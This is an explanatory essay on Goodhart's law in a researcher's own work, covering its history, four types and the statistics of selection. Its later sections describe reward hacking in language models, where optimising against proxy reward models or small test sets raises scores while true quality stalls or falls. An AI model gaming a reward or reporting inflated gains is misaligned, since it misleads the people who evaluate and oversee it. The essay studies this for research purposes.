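# Noticing Goodhart's law in one's own research: the kinds of Goodhart effect and how to detect them

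## What Goodhart's law says

Goodhart's law is the observation that once people optimise for a measure, it tends to stop tracking what they chose it to track. A school that rewards its teachers for exam results may get better results without educating its pupils any better. The law is named after Charles Goodhart, a British economist who advised the Bank of England from 1968 to 1985, and began as a remark about the money supply. Economists, auditors and machine learning researchers now apply it to almost any number that people try to raise or lower. Most of these uses concern somebody else's behaviour, such as that of a firm, a school or a civil servant, but the law also holds for a single researcher who guides her work by a number she chose herself.

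### The money supply and the remark of 1975

In the early 1970s central banks wanted to control inflation but could not set it directly, so many targeted the quantity of money, which they thought they might be able to manage. Money can be measured broadly (£M3 in Britain), including deposits that earn interest, or more narrowly (M1). Each country tended to choose the measure that had so far moved most steadily with national income, and hence with inflation. Goodhart writes in *Goodhart's law* (2018), his own account on a central-banking blog, that by 1975 many of these statistical relationships had broken down, and that the breakdown seemed most extreme for whichever measure the central bank had targeted.

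In *Whither Now?* (1997), Goodhart recalled that the Bank had asked him to find out whether the demand for money, meaning how much money people would hold, could be predicted from incomes and interest rates. His results, which the Bank published in 1970, suggested a fairly stable relationship for both broad and narrow money. The Bank preferred broad money as its main gauge. It also used his work as one argument for lifting the direct controls on bank credit that had applied more or less continuously since 1939. If the demand for money was stable and fell when interest rates rose, the Bank could restrain money growth through interest rates alone.

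The new system began in 1971. In 1972 and 1973 broad money grew far faster than incomes and interest rates could explain, and Goodhart's equation failed within a couple of years of his estimating it. Critics blamed lax policy, but Goodhart attributed much of it to the new system, which encouraged banks to compete for deposits by offering much higher interest. The rates rose so high that some borrowers could arguably profit by depositing the money they borrowed. Such loans would increase measured broad money without anyone spending more. The relationship for narrow money continued to hold.

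Goodhart stated this pattern at a conference in Sydney in 1975, in what he later called "a jocular footnote". He reprinted the conference paper in *Problems of Monetary Management* (Goodhart, 1984). The law is usually worded as "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". Goodhart has also quoted a narrower form, in which the collapse happens "whenever a government seeks to rely on" such a regularity.

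Goodhart has admitted that his remark rested on limited empirical observation and no deeper analysis. The period was also a poor test, because an oil shock, a jump in inflation and a property boom and bust would have weakened many economic relationships anyway. The comparison between the counts that central banks had chosen and those they had passed over pointed to targeting as the cause. But when a central bank picks the count that has fitted best so far, that fit is partly due to luck, which won't persist. The chosen count was therefore likely to show the steepest fall in fit even if no bank or borrower had changed its behaviour, although luck alone would not make it fit worse than the others.

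### Strathern's wording and Campbell's law

The wording that most people now quote comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who wrote "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure" in *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), a paper on the auditing of British universities. She was drawing on Keith Hoskin, who had written much the same thing in an essay on accountability the year before. Her example was the upper second-class degree. The more everyone expects students to get one, the less it distinguishes between them. Strathern's version leaves out governments and statistics, which makes it easy to apply in other fields. It also omits Goodhart's "tend to". A measure that has become a target may get slightly or much worse, depending on how hard people pursue it and on what connects it to the thing they want.

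Donald Campbell, an American psychologist, had arrived at a similar law for social indicators. His paper *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976) came out after the Sydney conference, but he had presented a version in Hungary in May 1974. In *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, Manheim (2020) credits the two men with noticing the problem independently, Campbell first. Campbell's law holds that the more people use a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, the more it will be subject to "corruption pressures", and the more it will "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". This claim is broader than Goodhart's because it includes harm to the activity being measured, as well as the number ceasing to be informative.

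One of Campbell's cases came from Texarkana, in the United States, where outside contractors gave extra teaching to children who had fallen behind. The contractors' pay depended on how much each pupil's test scores rose, and they taught the children the answers to questions on the final test. Campbell thought that achievement tests may well be valuable indicators of what pupils know when teachers aim at general competence, but that they lose this value when the scores become the goal of the teaching.

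### When a failure counts as a Goodhart effect

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) gives more exact terms for these ideas. The goal, G, is what a person wants, which they usually cannot observe directly. The proxy, M, also called a measure or metric, is the measurable quantity they use in its place. Both assign a number to every option or state of the world, but the person choosing sees only M.

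Suppose a basketball coach's goal is to find skilled players, and he uses height as a proxy because it correlates with skill and takes a minute to measure. In the simplest version of Manheim and Garrabrant's model, he considers only players whose height, M, is at least a cut-off, c. Raising c from 1.90 metres to 2.10 metres increases the optimisation pressure, which is how strongly he selects on the proxy. A researcher who tries several variants of a method and keeps the one with the best score also applies this pressure, and applies more of it when choosing from two hundred variants than from five.

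There are two ways to optimize for a proxy. In selection, the coach chooses among existing players by height. In intervention, he changes the proxy itself, for instance by issuing shoes with thick soles. Some failures can happen under selection alone, while others require intervention.

Manheim and Garrabrant define a Goodhart effect as occurring when optimisation causes the statistical relationship between goal and proxy to collapse. In milder cases the relationship only weakens, and the tall recruits are still better than average but less good than their height suggested. Because optimisation must be the cause, calling a failure a Goodhart effect means claiming that the proxy would have kept working if nobody had optimised for it. A coach who picked players by shirt number would have a worthless measure, but it was worthless before he started, and past results would have shown that. If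 the league changed its rules so that height mattered less, the link would also weaken, but the coach wouldn't have caused it. The oil shock may have been a similar outside cause in the 1970s.

A measure can pass a sound check before anyone optimises for it and still fail once people do. Goodhart's equation, for example, fitted the British data well in 1970. A Goodhart effect starts with a measure that works under ordinary conditions, so a good record under those conditions is not evidence that the effect won't occur.

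### Four types

In 2017 Scott Garrabrant proposed that the term "Goodhart's law" covers at least four different mechanisms, and he and David Manheim formalised them the following year. Readers discussing the original proposal illustrated each mechanism with basketball, using height as the proxy for ability.

- Regressional Goodhart: selecting for a high proxy score also selects for error in the proxy. A man in his twenties who stands 7 feet (2.13 m) would probably play rather well, but not to the standard of the NBA, the top professional league, whose most valuable player at the time of the discussion stood 6 feet 3 inches (1.91 m).
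- Extremal Goodhart: optimisation moves into a range where the old relation between proxy and goal no longer holds. Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8 feet 11 inches (2.72 m), owed his height to a pituitary disorder, needed leg braces to walk and died at 22.
- Causal Goodhart: an intervention raises the proxy by a route that does not pass through the goal. A team that put its players in high-heeled shoes would have taller players, who would also be slower and hurt their feet more often.
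- Adversarial Goodhart: another agent with different aims exploits or distorts the proxy. Young players know that scouts like height, and many exaggerate theirs; one Stanford graduate recalled simply telling his college's publicity man that he wanted to be 7 feet, and 7 feet he remained.

The types often occur together. In the British episode, banks and borrowers pursuing their own profit produced an adversarial effect, and the habit of choosing whichever count had fitted best so far added a regressional one. These labels fit the episode only loosely, because the four categories came decades later, and Manheim and Garrabrant say the categories do not match what Goodhart and Campbell originally discussed.

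### When one person plays every part

In all the early cases, one party picks the measure and another responds to the pressure. Goodhart wrote about a central bank and the commercial banks, Campbell about a school authority and its contractors, and Strathern about auditors and universities. Many definitions assume these two parties. In FORRT's *Goodhart’s Law*, a glossary entry on open research, the law is that measuring something changes "user behaviour", and people are expected to abuse and exploit the metrics of science. A reader could reasonably conclude that someone working alone and honestly doesn't need to worry about the law.

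A researcher who wants to understand a new field, though, might count the papers she reads each week. She chose the count, she is the one trying to raise it, and nobody else sees it. Every entry in her log is accurate, and she lies to no one. In her best week she reads fifteen papers. She credits the routine she followed that week and adopts it, although part of the score came from a run of easy papers (regressional). Until then, a higher count had usually meant that she understood more. She then pushes on to forty a week, which she can manage only by reading abstracts, and a higher count no longer means more understanding (extremal). Later she starts to favour short papers, which raises the count without teaching her any more than before (causal).

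Her honesty does not prevent regressional or extremal Goodhart, which need only a proxy that differs from the goal and a person who selects by it. The error in a score is the same size whether or not that person is sincere, and Manheim and Garrabrant hold that for an inexact metric the regressional effect "cannot be avoided". Causal Goodhart does require an intervention, but one person can make it in good faith. Manheim and Garrabrant trace this failure to a mistaken or missing understanding of cause and effect, or to a lack of foresight. Only adversarial Goodhart needs a second party, and it can still affect someone reading alone if the researchers she reads have split single studies into several thin papers to lengthen their publication lists.

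A researcher working alone also lacks a safeguard that the two-sided cases sometimes had. In Texarkana, an outside evaluator found out what the contractors were doing, but the only person who reads the lone researcher's result would like it to be good. Goodhart noticed the same weakness in public bodies. He wrote in *Goodhart's law* that authorities that have set a target often want to show that they have met it, and may change their own behaviour, or overlook manipulation by others, to claim a success. The Lucas critique, a related argument in economics, is about how people adjust their behaviour when a government changes its policy. Goodhart went further by treating the person who set the target as part of the problem too.

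A researcher can know exactly how many variants she tried and which ones she dropped, whereas a regulator usually has to guess what the regulated have been doing. She can also abandon a bad measure immediately, without renegotiating a contract. Both advantages depend on her remembering that the measure is only a stand-in for her goal. Most people thought it scandalous that the Texarkana contractors had taught the answers to the test, but the contractors argued that the agreed goal had been to raise scores on that one test. A researcher can also come to treat her measure as the goal, a lapse known as surrogation, without ever saying so, and she has no other party to object.

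## Selecting for a high score also selects for error

A researcher who scores many variants of a method and keeps the best will always run into regressional Goodhart, however careful she is. She can often estimate the size of the effect in advance, so she knows how far the chosen variant will normally fall short of its score and when to look for another cause.

### Goal plus error

Manheim and Garrabrant model the effect with one equation:

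M = G + X

G is the true quality of a variant, M is its score, and X is the error, the difference between the two. Some errors are luck, as when a test happens to contain questions that suit one variant. Others are lasting, like the error in judging a player's skill by his height. We assume for now that the errors average zero and are independent of G, so a good variant is as likely to be overrated as a bad one.

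A variant can reach a high score by being good, by having a large positive error, or by some of each. Most of the variants at the top of the ranking have some of each. How much of a score is real depends on how widely the goal and the error vary. If both follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), the expected quality of a variant with score m is

E[G | M = m] = μ + λ(m − μ), where λ = var(G) / (var(G) + var(X))

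Here μ is the average quality of all the variants, and the variance, var, is the square of the standard deviation. We can derive the formula by setting μ to zero. A variant of quality g scores m only if its error is m − g, and the probability of that combination is proportional to exp(−g²/2var(G)) × exp(−(m − g)²/2var(X)). As a function of g, this product is another bell curve, with its peak at λm.

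λ is the fraction of a score's distance from the average that the researcher should attribute to the goal rather than to error. It is 0.8 when the error's standard deviation is half the goal's and 0.2 when the error's standard deviation is double the goal's.

Suppose she tries 100 variants, and goal and error both have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The variances add, so the scores have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.4. The highest of 100 draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the highest score is about 3.5. Since λ is one half, the top-scoring variant's true value is about 1.8. The highest true value among the 100 variants is about 2.5, but she probably hasn't picked that variant.

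| Variants tried | Winner's score | Winner's true value | Overestimate | Best variant available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.6 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 3.9 |

Going from 100 variants to 10,000 raises the winner's score by almost 2 and its true value by almost 1, so the extra search does improve the winner, but only by about half as much as the increase in score.

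The error affects her forecast of the winner's quality more than her choice of winner. *Valuing Winners* (2026), a paper on randomised experiments, separates the two tasks: raw estimates should do well at picking the best treatment, but the winner's estimate is too high as a prediction of what that treatment will achieve. In the normal model, the variant with the highest score also has the highest expected quality, provided all the scores are equally reliable. If they aren't, a lower-scoring variant may have the higher expected quality. Suppose one variant scored 3.0 on a quick test whose error has a standard deviation of 2, and another scored 1.5 on a long test whose error has a standard deviation of 0.5. The formula gives expected qualities of 0.6 and 1.2, so she should take the variant with the lower score.

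### The winner's curse and the optimizer's curse

Economists call a similar effect in auctions the winner's curse. When several companies bid for the same oil field, each relying on its own estimate of the field's value, the highest bidder is likely to be one that overestimated it. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that this can also happen to one person choosing among several options. If she takes her estimates at face value and picks the option with the highest one, she should expect to be disappointed, even when each estimate is unbiased.

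In their simplest case, three options have the same true value and each estimate has an error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate is then 0.85 above the chosen option's true value on average. This gap shrinks when the options really differ, because the best one can win without much luck. According to Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction to the paper, the average gap is 0.54 when the true values are one standard deviation apart and 0.21 when they are two apart. They had originally reported 0.22 and 0.05 because of an error in their simulation, which made the gap seem to shrink faster than it does. The gap is largest when the options are nearly equal, which is common late in a project, when a researcher is tuning details.

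An ordinary margin of error doesn't account for this selection. In the 100-variant example, a standard 95% interval around the winning score runs from about 1.6 to 5.5. Such an interval should contain the true value 95 times in 100, but for a winner chosen this way it does so only about 60 times. In *Inference on Winners*, Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey (2019) also point out that the usual estimates are biased and the usual confidence intervals unreliable for the best policy in a trial and the best investment strategy in historical data.

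*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) measured the effect in language models that rewrite their own instructions. In each round, a language model proposed four rewrites, and the program kept the best one if it scored higher than the current instructions on a small set of questions. Hu and Tang also tested the instructions on 600 questions that played no part in the choice. For rewrites accepted in the first round, before the program had reused any questions, the scores overstated the gains by an average of 9.1 percentage points with 16 questions, 3.2 with 64 and 0.1 with 256. A version of the M = G + X model, using assumptions from an earlier pilot, gave 9.0, 3.8 and 1.3. The match was good only on average; on one task with 16 questions, M = G + X gave 7.0 points, but the real overstatement was 12.9.

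Usually a researcher is deciding whether to replace the method she already uses, so she needs to compare the new variant with that method rather than with an average variant. Suppose long use has shown that her current method's true value is 2.0. A new variant that won with a score of 3.5 looks better by 1.5, but its expected true value is 1.8, so switching would lose 0.2 on average. Hu and Tang describe an extreme case in which every proposed change is equally harmful. Every change the program accepts then shows a gain on the test, while real performance falls. They call this regressional Goodhart.

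They also found large overstatements when the starting point was already good. GEPA, an automatic tool for improving instructions, started from its own best earlier result and used 16 questions to choose among revisions. It reported a 25-point improvement on each of two tasks, but the real improvements were 1.6 and 4.1 points.

### When the error has a heavy tail

In all these calculations the errors follow a normal distribution, so very large errors are extremely rare. Some errors aren't normally distributed. For example, a bug that leaks the answers into a test can add more to a score than any real improvement could. A distribution is called heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential as x grows.

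Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that with such errors, hard selection can end up achieving nothing. Their theorem has these conditions:

- G and X are independent, and G has a finite mean.
- X is subexponential, which is slightly stronger than heavy-tailed. If X₁ and X₂ are two independent errors, then Pr(X₁ + X₂ > x) / Pr(X > x) approaches 2 as x grows. In other words, when two errors have a very large sum, one of them is almost always responsible for it.
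- The goal has a sufficiently lighter tail than the error: for some p > 1, tᵖ Pr(G > t) / Pr(X > t) approaches 0 as t grows.

Under these conditions, E[G | M ≥ t] approaches E[G] as the cut-off t rises. When the cut-off is very high, the variants that pass it are on average about as good as variants picked at random.

If the error is always at least 1 and exceeds x with probability 1/x³, a good variant with G = 1 needs an error of at least 4 to reach a score of 5, and a poor one with G = −1 needs at least 6. The good variant is then about 3.4 times as likely to reach 5. To reach 100, they need errors of at least 99 and 101, which are almost equally likely, so the good variant's advantage drops to about 6% and a score of 100 is hardly any evidence of quality. With standard normal errors, the good variant would be about 32,000 times as likely to reach 5, and its advantage would keep growing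 at higher scores.

The next table gives the average true value of the variants that survive selection. The goal has a standard deviation of 1 in both columns. The normal error also has a standard deviation of 1, and the heavy-tailed error just described has a standard deviation of 0.87.

| Share of variants kept | Average true value, normal error | Average true value, heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
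| Top 10% | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| Top 1% | 1.9 | 0.7 |
| Top 0.1% | 2.4 | 0.3 |
| Top 0.0001% | 3.5 | 0.03 |

The theorem concerns an infinitely high threshold, but in this example, raising the threshold starts to hurt well before that. With the heavy-tailed error, a researcher would do better to pick at random from the top tenth of scores than from the top hundredth.

Another theorem in the same paper covers errors whose tails fall off faster than any exponential, as the normal distribution's do. If such an error is independent of the goal and the goal has no upper limit, the expected goal rises without limit as the bar rises.

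*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak Goodhart's law, where pushing the measure further is useless for the goal, from a strong one, where it is harmful. El-Mhamdi and Hoang find the weak form when the goal has an upper limit and the error follows an exponential distribution; the expected goal then stays flat beyond a certain score. They find the strong form when the error follows a power law, as in the 1/x³ example, and the goal has a limit or a much thinner tail. As the score rises, the goal first improves and then gets worse, and among the top scorers a higher score goes with a lower goal.

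Their results also show that hard selection is safe when the goal has a heavier tail than the error. The highest scores are then an excellent guide to the goal. A researcher looking for the rare idea worth a hundred ordinary ones may therefore be right to select very strictly, as long as her errors are less extreme than the real differences between ideas.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest a rule of thumb for how selective to be. If ρ is the correlation between measure and goal, keeping a smaller share of the options than √(1/ρ² − 1) can be counterproductive. That means keeping at least 49% of the options for a correlation of 0.9, and at least 14% for 0.99. The rule is very cautious. In the heavy-tailed example above, where the correlation is about 0.76, the researcher would have to keep 87% of the variants to follow it, yet she gains by selecting down to about the top tenth. The rule is best read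 as a warning that a high correlation across all the options doesn't make extreme selection safe.

To find out which case she is in, she can start by plotting her scores. With 100 normally distributed scores, the best is on average only about 0.4 standard deviations ahead of the second best. A winner that is several standard deviations ahead may be a real discovery or a single huge error, so she should check for a bug before trusting it. Kwa and colleagues made a similar check on two reward models, which are programs that score a chatbot's answers in place of a human judge. Most of the score distributions they plotted looked roughly normal, and one was ambiguous. They also warn that in practice the error is probably not independent of the goal.

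### When the error depends on the goal

Independence fails whenever some kinds of option are harder to judge than others. In one of Kwa and colleagues' examples, which has no heavy tails, the goal is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. Options within 1 of the average get a normal error with a variance of 4, while the very good and very bad ones get no error. At every level of quality, the scores are right on average. Yet however high the bar, the expected goal of the selected options never passes 1, because almost everything that clears a very high bar is a middling option with a large error. Kwa and colleagues give the limit as 0, the overall average, but it is 1, because the better of these middling options need smaller errors to clear the bar and so make up more of the selection as it rises. A researcher could create this situation by carefully checking her exciting and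 disappointing results while leaving the unremarkable ones with a rough first estimate.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, asked more generally what changes without independence. When goal and error are jointly normal, very little does. For a high cut-off m, the expected goal is approximately

E[G | M > m] ≈ m × (a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

where a is the variance of the goal, b is the variance of the error and c is their covariance, which is positive if better options tend to have larger errors. With c at zero, the fraction is λ again. As long as the goal varies more than the error, the fraction is positive and the goal keeps rising with the score. If a is 4 and b is 1, for example, the researcher should believe 80% of a high score when c is 0, and about 71% when c is 1.

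Heavy-tailed errors can do much more harm when they depend on the goal. In another of their examples, worse options tend to have larger errors, and the errors have a heavy tail. Selection then drives the goal towards its lowest possible value. It does so faster when the tail of the error is somewhat lighter, which is the reverse of what the results for independent errors would suggest. A researcher therefore needs to know which options her measure scores too highly, as well as how heavy the tail of the error is. El-Mhamdi and Hoang constructed a still worse case, in which the goal falls without limit as selection tightens, even though the errors average zero and have the same variance at every level of the goal. Large errors in that case are most common among the worst options.

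### Why correlation falls within a shortlist

A drop in correlation is weaker evidence of trouble than it looks. In the example of the 100 variants, score and true value have a correlation of about 0.7. Suppose the researcher measures the true value of the ten highest scorers with a long, expensive test. Among those ten, she should expect a correlation of only about 0.37 between the test results and the original scores, even if nothing has gone wrong.

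Statisticians call this range restriction. A correlation of 0.7 means that the score accounts for 0.49 (0.7 squared) of the variance in true value, leaving 0.51 unaccounted for. Keeping the top tenth of a normal distribution shrinks the standard deviation of the scores to about 0.4 of its original value, and so their variance to about 0.16. The variance in true value that the score accounts for falls to 0.49 × 0.16, or about 0.08, while the other 0.51 is unchanged. The score now accounts for 0.08 out of 0.59, or about 13%, so the correlation falls to the square root of that, about 0.37. With only ten variants, the correlation she observes could easily be negative by chance.

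A better guide is the slope, which is how much true value rises for each extra point of score. In the normal model, the slope is λ in both the full set and the shortlist. If it is clearly flatter near the top, the score really is a weaker guide to true value there, as happens when errors are heavy-tailed. To compare slopes, she has to run the expensive test on a few variants from the middle and bottom of the ranking as well as on the best.

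The theoretical papers also describe Goodhart's law differently depending on which quantity they track. El-Mhamdi and Hoang track the correlation among the top scorers, so they report a very weak Goodhart's law even for normal errors, where the correlation falls towards zero extremely slowly. Majka and El-Mhamdi call the same case "benign" because the goal keeps rising.

### Whether regression to the mean counts as Goodhart's law

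Some readers of the four-part taxonomy object that its regressional type is just regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme results to be followed by more ordinary ones. The measure was imperfect before anyone selected by it, and if its errors are normally distributed, it is no worse at the top of the ranking than elsewhere. Strathern wrote of a measure that "ceases to be a good measure" and Goodhart of a regularity that collapses, but in the regressional case the regularity holds and the option with the highest score is still expected to be the best. On this view, Goodhart's law should cover only failures beyond the error that an imperfect correlation already implies.

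When errors are normal and independent, the objection is right about what Goodhart meant. A variant that scored 3.5 would have an expected true value of 1.8 even if the researcher had tested it in a routine check and never compared it with the others.

The category is still worth keeping, as long as she doesn't treat an ordinary regressional drop as proof that her measure has failed. Across all 100 variants the errors average zero, but the winner's error averages 1.8, and it would be larger if she had tried more variants. Optimisation has therefore produced the gap between what she expects and what she gets, even though it hasn't changed the relationship between score and goal. Changing only the shape of the error distribution can also turn this harmless case into one where the measure is useless among the highest scores, which anyone would call Goodhart's law. The equation and the act of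 selecting are the same in both cases, and she often can't tell beforehand which one she is in.

### Measuring the winner again

The way to test for regressional Goodhart is to measure the winner against the goal again, using data that played no part in the selection. If the first score was high partly by luck, a new measurement with independent error is unlikely to repeat that luck. The researcher who read fifteen papers in her best week could keep to that week's routine for another month. If she read that many mostly because the papers were easy, her weekly count will fall back towards its usual level.

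If a second measurement gives a similar score, that rules out luck, but not a flaw that both measurements share. A coach who measures a tall recruit again will get the same height, and has to watch him play to learn how skilled he is. Similarly, if a test's grader favours long answers, it will favour the same variant again on new questions. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) gives a mathematical example in which analysts choose a treatment with a model fitted to one part of their data and evaluate it with the other part. Because the model has the wrong form, the estimated result is close to the best possible, although the real result is zero.

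To judge a drop, the researcher needs to know how large a drop to expect. For normal errors, the expected fresh score is μ + λ(m − μ), which is also the winner's expected true value. She can estimate λ by measuring all the variants twice, since the correlation between two independent sets of scores equals λ. If each score is a percentage of correct answers, she can also calculate λ from a single round.

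Suppose she has 100 variants of a program that sorts documents, and tests each on its own random set of 100 documents. The scores average 70% and have a standard deviation of 6 points, which is a variance of 36. If a variant's true accuracy is 70%, its score would vary by chance with a standard deviation of √(0.7 × 0.3 / 100), or about 4.6 points, which is a variance of 21. That leaves 15 for real differences between variants, so λ is 15/36, or about 0.42. The best score will be around 85%. On 100 new documents, she should expect the winner to score about 70 + 0.42 × 15, or 76%, a drop of 9 points.

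The fresh score has an error too. In this example it would typically land within 5 or 6 points of 76%. With 1,000 new documents, the typical deviation would shrink to a little over 3 points, most of it due to uncertainty about how good the winner really is. Hu and Tang found similar limits in practice. They took runs that had chosen their instructions with 16 questions, and scored the starting and current instructions on 64 new ones. This removed the average bias from the reported gain and cut its typical error from 15.5 points to 5.7, using about a tenth of the resources the search took. The remaining error was still as large as a typical gain, and they estimate that detecting gains of a few points would take a few hundred questions.

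She should retest only the winner, or at least not use the new scores to choose again. If she retests the top ten and keeps whichever does best, the new winner's score will again be too high, though by less than before. Reusing one test set makes the overestimate worse.

If the winner scores about 76% on new documents, selection and luck explain the whole drop, and she can keep using the measure but report the lower figure. A score of 60% would be about three typical deviations below expectation, and worse than the average variant did in the first round. She should then check her estimate of λ and look for a bug in the original test. If the estimate holds up and she finds no bug, the new documents may differ from the old ones, or the search may have reached variants for which the score no longer measures what it did before.

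## Pushing a measure beyond the range where it was checked

Extremal Goodhart begins when optimisation takes a researcher outside the range in which she checked her measure. With the normal errors described in the last section, the winning option falls short of its score, but searching harder still leads to better options. In the extremal case, searching harder eventually makes the result worse, which can happen even if the measure contains no noise.

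### A simplified model and a change of regime

Manheim and Garrabrant describe two forms. In model insufficiency, a person's idea of how the proxy relates to the goal is a simplification that holds only over the range she observed. Suppose the researcher who counts papers tested her understanding only in her early weeks, when she read between one and five. Suppose also that reading M papers in a week gives her an understanding of

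G = M − M²/40

in arbitrary units. Between one and five papers, the straight line G = 0.125 + 0.85M is never off by more than 0.1, so she reasonably concludes that each extra paper adds about 0.85. At twenty papers the line gives 17, but the true figure is 10, which is the most she can achieve. At forty the line gives 34 and the true figure is zero. Luck plays no part in this, because the formula has no error term. She went wrong by ignoring the squared term, which was tiny in the weeks she looked at.

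In a change of regime, the relation between the measure and the goal changes beyond some point. Manheim and Garrabrant write this as G = M + x while M is at most a, and G = M + y above it. One of their examples is a wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than it was built for. If the gauge shows 50 metres per second in a wind of 70, the wind pushes on a roof with nearly twice the force the reading suggests, because the force grows with the square of the speed. Their other example is the relation between wind speed and height, which changes above the atmospheric boundary layer, the lowest part of the atmosphere, where the ground affects the wind. Even a perfect model of the relation within that layer would be wrong above it.

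Careful work within the old range can sometimes show that a model is simplified. With precise enough tests, the reader could detect the slight bend between one and five papers. But data from below the boundary layer can't show what happens above it, so the only way to guard against a change of regime is to check the measure again at the new level.

Trusting a relation outside the range of one's data is an old statistical mistake. It counts as extremal Goodhart only if the researcher left that range because she was optimising. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) says that extremal Goodhart can occur with little or no warning, since a proxy may show no weakness under mild optimisation.

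### When a high score leaves no room for the goal

Garrabrant's example shows how a limit on what is possible can produce the same reversal. Every option has a score and a true value, both normally distributed with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, with a correlation of 0.8 between them. The example then excludes every option outside a circle of radius 3, so the squares of the score and the true value add up to at most 9. For ordinary options the circle makes almost no difference, and each extra point of score goes with about 0.8 of true value. But an option with a score of 2.5 can have a true value of at most √(9 − 6.25), or 1.66. At a score of 2.9 the limit is 0.77, and at 3 it is 0.

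| Score | Forecast from ordinary options | Highest possible true value | Average true value | Options scoring higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 2.83 | 0.80 | 1 in 7 |
| 2 | 1.60 | 2.24 | 1.44 | 1 in 85 |
| 2.5 | 2.00 | 1.66 | 1.28 | 1 in 1,800 |
| 2.9 | 2.32 | 0.77 | 0.58 | 1 in 1.1 million |
| 3 | 2.40 | 0 | 0 | none |

The average true value peaks at about 1.45, at a score of about 2.1. Roughly one option in 130 scores higher than that, so a researcher who keeps the highest-scoring of about a hundred options does about as well as she can with this measure. The highest-scoring of a million options will typically score around 2.9 and have a true value of about 0.6, about the same as an option that scores 0.7.

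A check on a few hundred options would probably include none with a score above 2.5, so it would show a healthy correlation and no sign of the limit. In practice, limits like this often come from a fixed resource, such as time. The more papers the reader fits into a week, the less time she has to understand each one.

### The first careful measurement

Machine learning researchers had often seen a system get worse as its score went up, but human judgements cost too much for anyone to measure the effect carefully. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human judges with a large "gold" reward model, whose score they defined as the true value. The gold model compared 100,000 pairs of a chatbot's answers and labelled the better one in each. Gao and colleagues used most of these labels to train smaller reward models, which served as proxies.

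They then optimised a language model against each proxy in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning, a program repeatedly adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. They measured the optimisation pressure by how far the choice of answers had moved from the original model's, using the square root of a standard statistical quantity, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For best-of-n this distance is

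d = √(log n − (n − 1)/n)

with the natural logarithm. It grows slowly, from 1.2 for the best of 10 to 2.4 for the best of 1,000 and 3.2 for the best of 60,000.

As the pressure rose, the gold score first went up and then came down, while the proxy score went on rising. Two formulas fitted the gold score well:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

R is the improvement over the original model, and α and β are numbers fitted to the data. With α = 1 and β = 0.1, the best-of-n formula gives d − 0.1d². The improvement peaks at 2.5 when d = α/(2β) = 5, and falls back to zero at d = 10. These numbers are only for illustration, since a distance of 5 would mean picking the best of about 200 billion answers. For reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1), which is about 2.7 when α = 1 and β = 0.5.

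Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. They also found that the gold score fell less when the proxy was larger or had more training data. A larger language model didn't overoptimise more than a smaller one, and its gold score peaked at almost the same distance.

The pattern holds on average but not in every case. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the best of 10 answers by proxy score was a sponge. The best of 100 was a tornado, which had a much higher proxy score and a much lower gold score. The best of 30,000 was a pothole, which had a slightly higher gold score than the sponge.

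Gao and colleagues point out that independent normal noise could not have made the gold score fall. They expect the cause was mostly extremal Goodhart. For instance, if longer answers were better throughout the training examples, a proxy would keep scoring longer answers higher after the extra length had stopped helping. They did not test this explanation separately, and heavy-tailed errors could also make the gold score fall.

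The experiment also leaves out any gap between the gold model's scores and what people want, because the gold model is only a stand-in for human judgement. The proxies may share some of the gold model's errors because they are the same kind of program, in which case the experiment would understate the problem.

### What later work has confirmed and changed

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes the rise and fall as remarkably consistent across training methods and model sizes. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) treats it as a known weakness of best-of-n sampling. The pattern isn't universal, however. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Karwowski, Bai and colleagues built many small simulated worlds, gave each a true reward and a series of proxies at different distances from it, and optimised the proxies. The true reward rose and then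 fell in 19.3% of the experiments. This percentage depends on how they generated the rewards, so it is weak evidence of how often a real measure will fail.

Other shapes are possible. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) lists four for methods such as best-of-n: the true reward can rise steadily, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall from the start.

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the curve depends on the amount of data used to train the proxy. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with a much larger gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The highest gold score a proxy could reach grew roughly as the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. In the simplest version of their theory, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises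 the maximum gain by only about 41%. The logarithm without the square root fitted almost as well (an R² of 0.990 against 0.992 in their main test), so the exact form is uncertain, but both imply steeply diminishing returns.

Their theory also suggests how hard to search: the KL divergence should grow in proportion to the logarithm of the number of comparisons. The theory doesn't determine the constant of proportionality, so a researcher using best-of-n with 10,000 comparisons should choose among somewhere between about 100 and 10,000 options. The theory assumes that the options' values are independent and normally distributed, and Aouad and colleagues have not yet tested the rule with human judges.

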